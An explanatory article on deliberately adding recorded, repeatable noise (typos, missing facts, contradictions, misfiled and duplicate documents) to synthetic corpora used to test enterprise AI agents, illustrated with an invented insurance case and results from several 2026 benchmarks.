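# Adding controlled noise to synthetic test data for AI agents

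## Why synthetic test data is too clean

Controlled noise is damage that test builders deliberately introduce and record in the material they use to test AI agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as search or a database. Companies use agents for office and customer work, such as finding an answer in internal files, processing a refund or screening an insurance application. Real company records are confidential, so tests of this work often use a synthetic corpus, a set of documents, records and messages invented for the test. Invented material tends to be tidier than real material, which may raise an agent's score. Builders add noise to make the material more realistic.

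### The parts of a test

A test of an agent for office or customer work usually has five parts: a task, the documents, the tools, a simulated user (a language model that plays the customer or colleague) and an answer key with the correct outcomes. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) has all five. It includes 698 documents on an invented bank's products and internal procedures, and 97 tasks, such as replacing a lost card. The agent starts with 14 tools and has to discover others by reading the documents. The simulated customer follows some fixed rules and otherwise improvises. For example, if the agent freezes all three debit cards, the customer mentions that one has turned up in a jacket pocket. The answer key is a target state of the bank's database.

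That last choice is common because an agent's own report of its work proves little. An agent can say it has booked a flight, but Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the outcome as whether the reservation exists in the database. A key can also list things the agent must not do. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test set for customer-management software, includes such actions among its checks. Its simulated user sees only the agent's replies, not the tool calls or the database, much like a customer on the phone.

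In an invented example, Calder Roofing, a firm with 14 employees, asks an insurer for liability cover. The setting resembles UNDERWRITE, the insurance test in *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), where the agent consults written guidelines, tables of industry codes and an "appetite" table of the businesses the insurer wants. The agent must decide whether Calder qualifies for the insurer's small-business policy. According to a guideline in the documents, the policy accepts roofing contractors with annual revenue below $3 million who use no open flame on the roof. The agent's tools are a document search and a database of customers and industry codes. A model plays the owner, Dana Calder, and is told that the firm had revenue of $2.4 million last year, works on shingle roofs on houses and uses no torches. The answer key contains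 the decision "eligible" and the industry code for roofing contractors, and it requires the agent to establish both the revenue and the absence of open flame before deciding.

In the clean version, Dana's first message contains everything the agent needs: "We are a roofing contractor with 14 employees. Our revenue last year was $2.4 million. We replace shingle roofs on houses and use no open flame. We would like liability insurance." The agent looks up the code, reads the guideline and answers. Few owners of roofing firms write such clear and complete messages.

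### Why builders invent the data

Testers usually turn to synthetic data because the data that would make the best test belongs to customers and is confidential. Other substitutes are poor. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) describes software vendors' demonstration systems as holding little data and no history. Masking the sensitive parts of real records is safer than copying them whole. But according to *eVerse*, Salesforce's account of its own data generator, masking also removes the complexity and volume that make the work hard, so the agent looks better than it is. Microsoft's *Design synthetic test datasets for multi-agent evaluation* adds that testers cannot freely rewrite production samples to cover a rare case.

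Some teams do use real material. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is based on employees' sessions with an agent at one AI startup. The researchers recovered 5,291 candidate tasks from these sessions and kept 852. They published the method and the scores but not the data, so nobody outside can rerun the test, and the results describe a single company.

Inventing the company also makes it possible to know the right answers. With an archive of real email, somebody has to work out what was true and may get it wrong. In the benchmark that Gruenbaum and colleagues built, a program generates the company and then computes each answer from the finished records, for example the median time to resolve a support ticket. The program takes a random seed, a number that fixes every random choice. The same seed produces the same company on any machine, so two teams that test their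 agents a year apart can use identical files. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) gives another reason to invent the company: a model cannot recall an invented firm from its training data, so a right answer has to come from the documents.

### Where the tidiness comes from

Synthetic test data is too clean partly because of the language models that write it. Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, generated about 500,000 documents for an invented software company and found the chat threads unrealistically focused. In real threads, colleagues wander off the subject, misunderstand each other and interrupt. Simulated customers are also too easy to deal with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) put 451 real people in the customer's place and found that the language models were more cooperative than the people, more uniform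 in style and quicker to give complete information. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports polite phrases in 39.2% of simulated users' turns, against 19.9% for real people. Dsouza and colleagues had to instruct their simulated user to give no more than two facts per reply, because it otherwise tended to give everything at once.

The rest of the cleanliness comes from the builders' quality control. Salesforce's generator deletes records that resemble each other too closely and checks every record against the records it depends on. Without such checks, the database might not load or the answer key might be wrong. But the checks also remove the near-identical accounts and mismatched entries that a working sales database collects over the years. *WINSYN* (Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) goes further to keep its answer key reliable. It sets the answers before generating any emails,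 and the emails may add only details that don't change those answers.

The same researchers describe real workplace data using the example of a team of twenty people who work on a project for three months, revise their plans along the way, and leave behind emails, chats, documents and meeting transcripts. Answering a question about that work often requires several items. A decision may first come up in an email, change in a later discussion, be justified in a planning document and finally appear in a ticket. The items also don't link to one another. If a customer reports a bug, a support worker mentions it in a chat channel and a developer opens a ticket, the reader has to work out that these belong together. Later items contradict earlier ones, though the record should also contain an explanation for the change.

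Much of the meaning in real email is unstated because writers assume a shared history and vocabulary. A reply of "sounds good" to a whole mailing list can commit people to a plan and close the discussion, and an unanswered email can mark an option the team did not pursue. Hallway conversations leave no written record. Sutradhar and colleagues describe these features but do not count them. Their own four email collections reproduce only some of them, with no company jargon and no contact with customers, and the researchers did not measure how closely the collections match real mail. A builder can learn from their account which features are missing, but not how often each should appear.

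### What makes noise controlled

To restore some of the mess, a builder starts with the base corpus, the synthetic corpus before any noise is added. Noise is controlled when the builder chooses it, records it and can repeat it. The record consists of the kind of noise, the dose (how much noise is added, such as the share of documents changed), the location (down to the file or conversation turn), the random seed, and an untouched copy of the clean corpus.

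Accidental flaws do not meet this standard. Sun and colleagues found malformed metadata and file names containing control characters in their first corpus, and removed them by hand. Such flaws might well cause an agent to make mistakes, but without a record nobody could say how many there were or how much they affected its performance.

Gruenbaum, Zavida and colleagues (2026), in *Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon*, plant duplicates, empty fields and inconsistent spellings in a fixed 3% of records. A seed fixes the order of a computer's random numbers. If the whole generator drew on one sequence, a single extra typo would shift every later draw and change customers' names and ticket dates. The generator therefore gives each of its 21 parts its own sequence, including one for imperfections. With this design, adding typos to the insurer's files would not change Calder's revenue.

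Keeping a clean copy of the test data protects the answer key from the noise. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) corrupted clean public data to resemble what six companies had described to them, and derived the right answers from the original data. They also keep a file of hints that lists the changes. A clean copy also lets the same agent attempt the same task with and without the noise, which is the only direct way to see the noise's effect.

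### Four kinds of noise, one roofing firm

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists ten types of noise drawn from logs of real conversations, five for users and five for tools. They include ambiguous instructions, inconsistent instructions and redundant information. A shorter list groups noise by its effect on the facts the agent needs. Noise can make those facts messier, remove them, add a conflicting version, or surround them with other information.

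Surface noise changes how information is written but not the information itself. Dana now writes: "hi need liability insurence for my roofing co, 14 guys, did abt 2.4M last yr, shingle only no torches". The answer key stays the same. The agent has to read "2.4M" as $2.4 million and connect "torches" with "open flame" in the guideline, which should not be hard. Surface noise can do more harm in a database. Ma and colleagues store contract amounts as 1500000, 1.5M or "one million five hundred thousand dollars", and a query that compares numbers will miss rows unless the agent notices and cleans the column first. A slip that turns 2.4 into 24 is not surface noise, because it changes a fact.

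Information loss removes or blurs a fact the agent needs. Dana writes, "We do roofs and some other outside jobs and need insurance." Microsoft's guide includes vague requests like this, such as a search for "something sweet for a gift" at an online chocolate shop. Dana's message omits the revenue and the flame, but the model playing Dana still has both, so the agent can reach the right decision by asking two questions. An agent that assumes a small firm and answers "eligible" is right by luck, and the test catches this only because it bans deciding early.

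Suppose the builder also deletes the revenue from Dana's briefing, and no record contains it. "Eligible" is then no longer correct, so the builder has to change the answer key to say that the agent should report that the insurer cannot decide yet. The task is still solvable, which means that the agent can still reach the correct outcome, even if that outcome is to ask a question or report that information is missing. Wang and colleagues require tasks to remain solvable under all their noise, so that failures are caused by the agent rather than the test.

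Contradiction adds a second version of a fact. Dana's message gives $2.4 million, while a broker's note in the customer database gives $3.4 million, which is over the limit. The decision depends on which figure the agent uses. The builder has to know which one is true and give the agent some way to find out, such as a date on the note, a rule on which source prevails, or a customer the agent can ask. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), planted chat messages wrongly state that a solved support ticket is open again. The grading code stores both the true status and the planted one, so it can detect an answer that came from the planted messages. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) separates conflicts between sources, like the broker's note, from conflicts over time. An old guideline with a $2 million limit, left in the folder beside the current one, would be a conflict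 over time, and an agent that used it would wrongly rule Calder out.

Irrelevant material surrounds the needed facts but removes none of them. Dana opens with the hail season, the price of a new van and a complaint about the insurer's website before getting to the insurance. A search for "Calder" also returns Calder Roofing Supplies, a wholesaler with a different industry code. None of these details conflict, and the answer key does not change. The agent takes more steps, and it fails if it uses the wholesaler's record by mistake.

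### From single sentences to whole companies

Before 2025, perturbation tests of language systems mostly changed single sentences. A tester misspelled a word or swapped in a synonym and checked whether a classifier or translation program gave a different result. Database researchers have similarly planted errors in table cells since at least 2015. In agent tests, the noise has to cover the whole corpus and the conversation, because the agent can look elsewhere for information. If the builder cuts the revenue from Dana's message but leaves it in the customer database, the agent can still find it. If the builder changes the figure in only one place, the sources contradict each other, whether or not the builder intended that. Sun and colleagues misfile documents and add near-duplicates across their half a million files, and Wang and colleagues alter both what users write and what tools return.

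*SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) objects to adding noise afterwards because it damages tables or documents in isolation, with no business event to explain the damage. It proposes simulating the events instead. For example, an invented coffee shop starts recording customers' choice of milk on its third day. This leaves a frozen copy of the old sales table, blanks in the new column for the first two days, and a memo announcing the new menu. An agent that reads the memo can work out why the blanks are there, which it couldn't do if a program had scattered them at random. The objection matters most for contradictions and missing facts, where the explanation often leads to the right answer, and much less for spelling errors like Dana's.

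## Choosing which noise to add and how much

The kind and amount of noise determine whether a test is harder or easier than the real job. If one in twenty real roofing firms leaves out its revenue, but the builder removes the revenue from half of the test messages, the insurer will learn little from the agent's score about how it would perform in an ordinary week. The builder needs a reason for each kind of noise and for how much of it to add.

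### What can justify a choice

Builders can choose noise based on logs of real conversations, advice from people who know the work, published research, or guesswork. Only logs show how often a problem occurs in the relevant setting, but they can miss rare problems. A problem that affects one inquiry in 1,000 has an 82% chance of not appearing in a sample of 200. If a builder reads 200 inquiries and never sees the problem, its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Some noise is also hard to spot in logs, such as a missing fact that no clerk asked for later.

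Experts can supply the rare cases. An underwriter knows which omission would change a decision and can spot a message that no roofing firm owner would write. UNDERWRITE used expert review partly for this reason. Experts are less reliable at estimating how often each case occurs, because people tend to remember strange and expensive cases better than ordinary ones.

Published research is a good source of kinds of noise to add. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, covers tool errors that produce no error message, such as a search that returns a similar but wrong product. It lists seven types of error drawn from earlier taxonomies and includes test cases for all of them except stale information. A list like this shows which kinds of noise are worth considering, but not how common they are at a particular company. Published rates may not apply to that company either. For example, the finding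 that real people use polite phrases about half as often as simulated ones is a useful target for tone only if the company's customers resemble the people in that study.

A builder can guess how much noise to add if they try several amounts. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) made tools fail with a probability of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The Claude model still succeeded on 40–45% of tasks at the highest rate, while the Llama model fell from 20% to 8%. A builder who doesn't know the real failure rate can therefore rely on a guess when testing the Claude model, but not the Llama model.

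### From a log to a table of doses

The builder starts with a random sample of conversations, including those that went well. A sample of complaints would overstate the noise.

The next step is to identify the kinds of mistakes. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) classifies the mistakes of agents rather than customers, but its procedure would work for either. A language model first described the annotated errors without a list to choose from, so that unexpected kinds could emerge. The researchers worked through the errors in 58 batches and merged the results in stages into 18 kinds, grouped in six families. They defined what each kind includes and excludes, relabelled the errors with the finished list, and looked for kinds that were easy to confuse.

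The next step is to count how often each category occurs. *Agent-Diff* (2026), which also covers agents' errors, marks each category as present or absent in each run, so one run can count towards several categories. Reasoning failures appeared in 53.6% of runs, wrong parameters in 43.3% and wrong choices of operation in 10.3%, which already adds up to more than 100%. The categories of noise in customers' messages overlap in the same way, since a message full of typos may also leave out the revenue.

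An error rate applies only to the population it was measured in. *Taxi* (2026) used a model to score 11,760 steps taken by agents looking for security flaws in code, then derived 28 categories of mistake from the 594 highest-scoring steps. The Claude model repeated a call unchanged 2.6 times per 1,000 steps, compared with 11.4 times for Gemini 2.5. Customers probably differ at least as much, so an insurer that measures the typo rate in messages sent from phones shouldn't apply it to emails from brokers.

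The table below shows the result for an invented case, in which the insurer reads 400 inquiries and builds a test with 200 tasks.

| Kind of noise | Inquiries (of 400) | Frequency | Amount when present | Dose in the test (200 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and abbreviations | 228 | 57% | About three per message | 114 tasks, three each |
| Missing fact needed for the decision | 132 | 33% | One fact in two thirds of cases, two in the rest | 44 tasks lose one fact, 22 lose two |
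| Irrelevant material | 72 | 18% | About half of the message | 36 tasks, half of the message |
| Contradictory figures | 8 | 2% | One pair of figures | 4 tasks, one pair each |

Setting the amount of noise means choosing how many tasks to affect and how much noise to add to each. Only the counts need to be exported from the log, so the customers' messages stay confidential.

If the builder picks the tasks for each row independently, about 19% of tasks will have both typos and a missing fact. The real share could be much higher, since people who type in a hurry probably also leave things out. The builder can avoid this mismatch by drawing a real inquiry at random for each task and copying its combination of noise, but not its text. The last row is based on only eight cases in 400, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 4%. Its four tasks are also too few to show how well an agent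 handles contradictions.

### Noise tuned to hurt a strong agent

To choose the kinds of noise in AgentNoiseBench, Wang and colleagues annotated logged conversations by hand, counted the kinds they found, and kept those that were both common and hard to deal with. They published neither the number of conversations nor the frequencies, so other builders can reuse the kinds of noise but not the amounts. They chose the wording of the noise in a very different way.

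The paper illustrates all ten with an airline passenger who wants to know how many suitcases the reservation allows. The true record shows an economy ticket with one bag.

| Source | Kind | What changes in the example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Ambiguous instructions | The passenger no longer mentions the reservation |
| User | Inconsistent instructions | The passenger thinks the limit is either one or three |
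| User | Redundant information | The passenger asks the same thing twice |
| User | Topic drift | The passenger also asks about meals and aisle seats |
| User | Boundary probing | The passenger asks about taking an extra bag or avoiding the fee |
| Tool | Execution failure | The reservation system returns an error |
| Tool | Incomplete response | The cabin class and the number of paid bags are missing |
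| Tool | Erroneous output | The record shows first class and three bags |
| Tool | Misleading signal | A note claims that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra bags free |
| Tool | Redundant information | The record includes timestamps and a log number |

A language model, the generator, writes the noise. Wang and colleagues do not retrain it. They search for the instructions that make its noise as harmful as possible to a reference agent, OpenAI's o3:

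θ* = arg max_θ L_deg(A_ref, G(x; θ)), subject to I_solvable(G(x; θ)) = 1

In this formula, x is a single input to the agent, either a user message or a tool result. G is the generator and θ is its system prompt, so G(x; θ) is the noisy version of x. A_ref is the reference agent, and L_deg measures how much the noise lowers its performance. I_solvable is 1 if the task is still solvable and 0 if it isn't. The arg max gives θ*, the prompt that causes the largest drop while keeping the task solvable. The researchers revise the prompt repeatedly to increase the drop, then freeze it and use it to generate the noise for every agent in the test.

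The solvability check is important, but the paper does not explain how it works. The suitcase example gives some reason to doubt the check, because the erroneous output changes one bag to three and contains nothing that points to the true number. An agent can solve the task only if a second call returns the correct record or another source contradicts the first output.

Wang and colleagues tested 24 models, some with reasoning both on and off. They used a quarter of the tasks from each scenario in τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for businesses such as shops and airlines, and in VitaBench, which covers food delivery, in-store services and travel. They also used 500 search questions, drawn from two datasets, that require facts from several documents. These questions involve no user, so the researchers added only tool noise to them. They ran each task four times. Success required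 a correct result and valid steps along the way, which rules out answers that are right by luck.

GPT-5.2 scored 0.81 on τ²-bench without noise, 0.72 with user noise and 0.61 with tool noise. On VitaBench, either kind of noise lowered its score from 0.53 to 0.45, and on the search questions tool noise lowered it from 0.49 to 0.37. The average loss across models and tests was 20.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that tool noise does more harm because a model can often guess what a confused user meant but not what a database contains.

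The noise was designed to hurt o3, but o3 had the smallest relative losses of any model tested on τ²-bench. Its score fell from 0.70 to 0.57 with tool noise and to 0.68 with user noise. The noise clearly carries over to other agents, as the researchers intended, but it is not the worst case for them. A search against GPT-5.2 might well find noise that lowers its score more.

The results for individual kinds of noise are less trustworthy, and they don't support ranking the kinds by how much harm they do. According to the paper, contradictory instructions are the most harmful user noise and ambiguity does little damage, but in its detailed results for retail tasks, ambiguity hurt every model more than contradiction did. GPT-5.2 fell from 73.2% to 55.2% with ambiguity and to 59.1% with contradiction. On airline tasks, boundary probing left the scores of all sixteen models unchanged to the decimal,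 which is hard to believe. On delivery tasks, o3 rose from 39% to 56% when users added redundant information. The delivery scores without noise also differ between the user noise results and the tool noise results, with GPT-5.2 at 51.0% in one and 62.1% in the other.

Most models' performance dropped more when the noise came in the middle of a task than at the beginning or end. Wang and colleagues think this is because agents are still cautious early on and have few choices left near the end. A builder who puts all the noise in the first message may therefore underestimate its effect.

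Newer models have replaced GPT-5.2 and o3, and later runs of the same test cover only smaller models. Qwen3-32B scored 49.1% on clean retail tasks and 31.1% on noisy ones in *Learning to Act under Noise*, by an overlapping team (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026). For more recent large models, the closest comparison is *AgentPerturb*, by Xu, Han and colleagues (2026). They altered one of four inputs at a time: the user's message, the written procedures, the context from earlier in the work, or the tool descriptions. Each change removed something, added something irrelevant or made something false, which gives twelve combinations. They tested ten models on 25 office tasks from banking, consulting and law, and 25 tasks that use ordinary software.

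Every model's score fell, by an average of 21.8% on the office tasks and 26.4% on the software tasks. On the office tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 85.5 to 80.6 and Claude Opus 5 from 81.0 to 68.2. The figures for individual models are rough, because there were only 25 tasks and each model attempted each version once. The results also can't be used to tell whether models have improved since AgentNoiseBench, because both the tasks and the noise are different.

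### Worst-case or representative noise

AgentNoiseBench uses something close to worst-case noise, which is chosen to lower an agent's score as much as possible. The insurer's table lists representative noise, which matches the kinds and frequencies found in a real setting. A builder who confuses the two can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct score, for example by treating a worst-case score as an estimate of how the agent will perform in real use.

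Worst-case noise is an efficient way to find weaknesses. The insurer might read thousands of ordinary inquiries before finding the one phrasing that leads its agent to skip the question about open flame, while an automatic search could find it in an afternoon. The developers can then fix the problem before any customer encounters it.

But a worst-case score does not estimate ordinary performance. Suppose the insurer's agent makes the right decision in only half of the tasks with carefully written contradictions. Contradictions occur in 2% of real inquiries, and most are easier to handle than those in the test, so the agent could still handle the great majority of inquiries correctly. The score can also mislead the insurer in a comparison of two agents, since the one that handles contradictions better may be worse at reading abbreviations, which appear in more than half of all messages.

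The most damaging noise in one setting may also be fairly harmless in another. Xu and colleagues broke down the results for five of their models. False procedures did the most damage on the office tasks, but only slightly more than several other combinations. On the software tasks, removing information from the user's message did far more damage than anything else. A company that copied its worst-case noise from a published test could easily test for the wrong weakness.

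Representative noise gives a fair estimate of how the agent will perform in an ordinary week, but it can miss rare and expensive failures. Suppose one roofing firm in 1,000 says that it uses no torches and then mentions, in a remark about a flat roof, that it does. If the agent answers "eligible", the insurer takes on a fire risk that its guidelines exclude. A representative test of 200 tasks has only about an 18% chance of including such a message, so an agent that makes this mistake every time could still get an excellent score.

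It is better to build two sets of tasks and report them separately. One follows the table and estimates ordinary performance. The other contains noise that experts fear or an automatic search has found, with perhaps 50 tasks for each serious kind to give a meaningful failure rate. Averaging the two scores would not show how the agent performs in real use, so a combined score must weight each kind of noise by its real frequency.

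Noise can also be neither worst-case nor representative. The benchmark in *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) uses noise that was not designed as an attack. Each noisy task keeps the clean task's goal, correct answer and scoring, and the evidence remains accessible. Such noise is milder than an optimised attack, but it would be representative only if its frequencies matched those in real use.

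### Setting the strength in layers

After choosing the kinds of noise, the builder needs a way to adjust the amount. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a language model called the Distractor that rewrites users' messages in three layers, in *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models*. They built it to produce training data for assistants that adapt to individual users, but the design also suits agent tests.

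The first layer is surface noise, such as typos, casual phrasing or odd punctuation. The second is information loss, where the user's aim is clear but a detail such as a deadline, budget or flight destination is vague or missing. The third is semantic ambiguity, where the aim itself becomes uncertain because the user asks for two things at once, contradicts an earlier request or changes their mind halfway through. Dana might ask for liability insurance and then write, "actually maybe just the vans for now, what do you think?" This layer roughly matches contradiction. None of the three is meant for irrelevant material such as the hail season.

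The Distractor has separate settings for how often and how strongly it changes messages, with different values for opening messages and later replies. PersonaGym's documentation, *Distractor System*, suggests adding noise to 25% of messages and dividing it 50/30/20 between the three layers. If each noisy message gets one layer, 12.5% of all messages receive surface noise, 7.5% lose information and 5% become ambiguous. Each layer also has probabilities for specific kinds of noise, such as 0.3 for typos in the surface layer and 0.7 for self-contradiction in the ambiguity layer, so 3.75% of all messages contain typos and 3.5% contain contradictions. Few real inboxes contain nearly as many contradictions as typos, but a builder would not notice this mismatch from the 50/30/20 split alone.

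The documentation describes surface noise as the most common type and ambiguity as the least common, but gives no data for the weights. Human raters in the paper gave the noisy messages 4.94 out of 5 for plausibility, which means that a real user might well write any one of them, but doesn't show that real users write them in these proportions.

The boundaries between the layers also need checking. The documentation gives the fragment "I need help with…" as an example of surface noise, but the fragment leaves out what the user needs help with. Losing that information could change the answer key in an agent test. PersonaGym makes such errors easy to find because it stores the original text, the noisy text, the layer and the specific changes for each message.

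Noise at a higher layer, or a bigger change, does not always do more harm. Xu and colleagues tested changes to tools on one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Rewriting a tool's description lowered the model's success rate by 21.1 points, while removing a whole tool lowered it by 5.3. A missing tool is obvious, but a false description causes no error message, so the agent has no reason to doubt it. Each group had only 19 cases and the tasks differed, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Still, a builder should record the dose as what was changed and measure the harm by testing.

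Some researchers adjust the noise according to the agent's performance. Chen and colleagues train agents on a mix of clean and noisy runs. When the gap in success rate between the two falls below five percentage points, they make the noise more severe and increase the share of noisy runs, up to half, to keep the training difficult. Adjusting noise this way in a test would be a mistake, because a strong agent would face more noise than a weak one and their scores would not be comparable.

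The insurer could keep the Distractor's layers and replace the weights with its own counts. Typos and abbreviations would then affect 57% of messages rather than 3.75%, and missing facts 33% rather than 7.5%. It would also have to allow several layers per message, because real customers who write "2.4M last yr" often also forget to mention the torches.

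## Varying formats, misfiling documents and adding duplicates

An agent that screens Calder Roofing reads Dana's messages and the insurer's files. In the base corpus, every guideline has the same headings, every date has the same format and every file is in the right folder. Builders can degrade these files in at least eight ways, each of which gives the agent extra work.

| Change | Example in the insurer's files | What the agent must now do |
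|---|---|---|
| Layout | The revenue limit moves from a sentence to a table on page four | Read the table's headings to see what the figure means |
| Date and number formats | One file has "$3M", another "3,000,000" | Convert the values before comparing them |
| Missing field | Calder's record has no industry code | Look the code up elsewhere, or ask |
| Placeholder text | The revenue field contains "TBC" or 999999 | Treat the value as missing |
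| Scan error | A scanned guideline reads "$3 mi11ion" | Recognise the damage and look for another copy if a digit is in doubt |
| Misfiling | The roofing guideline is in the motor insurance folder | Search outside the expected folder |
| Outdated near-copy | Last year's guideline, with a $2 million limit, is still in the folder | Find both versions and work out which one applies |
| Irrelevant file | A search for "roof" returns a note about repairs to the insurer's office | Recognise that the file doesn't matter |

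Format changes are surface noise only if the agent can still recover the original value. "04/03/26" could mean 4 March or 3 April, so the file needs a second date, such as 04/27/26, to show that the month comes first. A scan error that turns a 3 into an 8 changes the revenue limit from $3 million to $8 million. A firm with revenue of $5 million would then look eligible, and the agent could solve the task only if it could find a clean copy.

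It is safer to write the outdated copies from clean originals before adding scan errors, changing formats or moving files. If the builder adds scan errors to a guideline and then asks a language model to write last year's version of it, the model may copy the errors, correct them or misread a figure.

### Errors inside a record

Agents repair some of these errors easily and miss others. *Cleaning Maintenance Logs with LLM Agents for Improved Predictive Maintenance* (Dimidov, Hawlader et al., 2025) tests agents on six kinds of error in the repair log of an invented vehicle fleet. The kinds of error come from the real logs of a Colombian industrial group. The paper's program generates a clean log and then a noisy version of it, but adds no noise to the vehicle register, repair catalogue or daily odometer readings. The agent receives one log entry at a time and can query the other tables. It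 must accept the entry, reject it or correct one field.

The table shows the percentage of entries that three of the six models handled correctly.

| Log entry | Right action | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-120b | Nemotron Nano 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | Accept | 99.3 | 97.3 | 96.7 |
| Test of the computer system | Reject | 99.7 | 94.7 | 98.7 |
| Vehicle from outside the fleet | Reject | 98.7 | 94.7 | 100 |
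| Missing value | Fill in | 100 | 99.3 | 0.7 |
| Typo or invalid label | Correct | 83.7 | 81.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong kind of vehicle identifier | Replace with the licence plate | 27.7 | 9.3 | 0 |
| End date too late | Correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The missing values were probably easy for the larger models to fill in because each entry also had a short note naming the part and the work done. To fix an identifier, the agent had to look the vehicle up in the register. A wrong end date could be detected only from the odometer readings, which might show that a van covered 200 km on a day when it was logged as being in the workshop. The wrong dates looked normal, so the agent had no obvious reason to check them, and none of the six models corrected any. All six date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

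Dimidov and colleagues used 30 entries of each kind and 30 clean ones, which makes the kinds easy to compare. But they point out that real logs have far more typos than test entries, so an average over all the kinds means little. The difference between the rows is more useful to the insurer's builder. It is worth recording whether the evidence against each planted error is in the same record or in another table.

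### Changes of format

The evidence on formats is weaker. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*, Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models four office tasks: summarising support cases, summarising chats, answering questions from documents and extracting details into a form. They based the inputs on 420 invented IT problems, changed one thing at a time, and compared each answer with the model's answer to the original prompt. Their score is 100 minus the percentage of answers that changed in both meaning and quality.

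Models are not perfectly consistent even when the prompt stays the same, and two runs of the same prompt scored 94.3 on average. Asking for the answer in a structured data format such as JSON or XML lowered the score by 10.3 points, to 84.0. Small edits to spelling, punctuation or tone lowered it by 8.8 points. Rearranging the prompt, which included changing the order of the documents, lowered it the most, by 18.0 points. This last result matters to anyone who adds files to a corpus, because extra search results also change the order in which the agent reads the useful ones.

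The 10.3 points come from varying the format of the answer, not of the stored documents, so they don't measure what happens when a company's files come in mixed layouts. The score also counts improved answers as changes, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers. The average hides large differences between models. GPT-5.2 lost only about two points, while Ministral 3 8B scored 96 when asked for Markdown and 58 when asked for YAML. A builder who varies formats should therefore report results for each one separately, since an agent may handle four formats well and fail on the fifth.

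### Half a million documents from one invented company

Misfiled documents, near-copies and irrelevant files only cause problems when there is a lot to search. Sun and colleagues filled EnterpriseRAG-Bench with 511,962 documents from Redwood Inference, an invented AI company. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and a language model writes an answer based on them. The documents come from nine sources. Slack chats make up more than half and Gmail threads about a quarter. The rest are files from Google Drive, sales records, meeting transcripts, code reviews, wiki pages and tickets from two systems.

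The researchers first worked with a language model to write a company overview, a list of initiatives, a staff directory, a folder structure and notes on what each folder should contain. They split the initiatives into projects of about 100 documents each. When the model wrote a project document, it could read the others in the project, so the documents refer to the same meetings and decisions. For most of the corpus, a cheaper process gave the model only the overview, the initiatives, the folder's notes and the names of other files on the same topic.

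The detailed list of topics was essential. When the model wrote 100 documents from the company overview alone, more than 40 were very similar to another document in the set. The researchers suppressed these accidental duplicates and then deliberately added near-copies.

The researchers added four kinds of noise. A program moved 5% of the documents to a random folder within the same source. A language model moved another 3% to a wrong but plausible folder, such as a neighbouring one. The model also wrote near-copies of documents with some facts changed, and it filled folders for topics such as memes and hackathons with informal, off-topic files. They don't report how many near-copies they added, and they say only that the number of off-topic files is small.

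Some of the details are worth copying. The program picks files by walking through the folder tree, because sampling from the whole corpus would mostly select Slack documents and leave the small sources too clean. Misfiled documents stay within their source, since a ticket with an "assignee" field would make no sense in a chat channel. The misfiling rates of 5% and 3%, which together affect about 41,000 documents, are less useful because the researchers don't say why they chose them.

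A near-copy can be in a different source from the original. For example, the model might receive a sales record and the notes for a chat channel, and write a chat thread that changes one fact from the record. The program stores the pair and later gives both documents to the model, which writes a question that requires the reader to decide which one supersedes the other. The answer key lists the current facts and the claims an answer must not make. At the insurer, the question might be "What is the revenue limit for roofing contractors?" A correct answer would have to give $3 million, and any answer that gave last year's $2 million as the limit would fail.

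### What the three search methods scored

Sun and colleagues tried three ways of finding documents for their 500 questions. Keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. Vector search converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and finds the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's, so it can match texts that use different words. Both return ten documents. The third method is an agent that spends up to ten minutes per question exploring the folders and reading files with standard shell commands. GPT-5.4 wrote and graded the answers for all three methods.

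The table shows the percentage of correct answers, overall and for seven of the ten types of question.

| Questions | Keyword search | Vector search | Shell agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (500) | 68.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |
| Basic (175) | 79.4 | 50.3 | 65.7 |
| Different wording from the document (125) | 44.8 | 32.8 | 42.4 |
| Several documents from one project (40) | 60.0 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Conflicting information (20) | 90.0 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
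| Every relevant document needed (20) | 40.0 | 40.0 | 35.0 |
| Informal and off-topic files (20) | 85.0 | 75.0 | 90.0 |
| Answer not in the corpus (20) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Vector search did worst even on questions worded differently from the document, which should have suited it. The researchers suggest this is because embedding models learn from public text, which contains little company vocabulary, such as project codenames. The agent gave the most complete answers, with 61.1% of the required facts, compared with 56.0% for keyword search. It also retrieved only two useless documents per question, while the other methods retrieved about nine.

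Keyword search scored 90% on conflicting information, but that is only 18 correct answers out of 20, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The model also wrote each of these questions from both versions, so the questions are about the conflict, while most people who ask about a revenue limit don't know that there are two guidelines.

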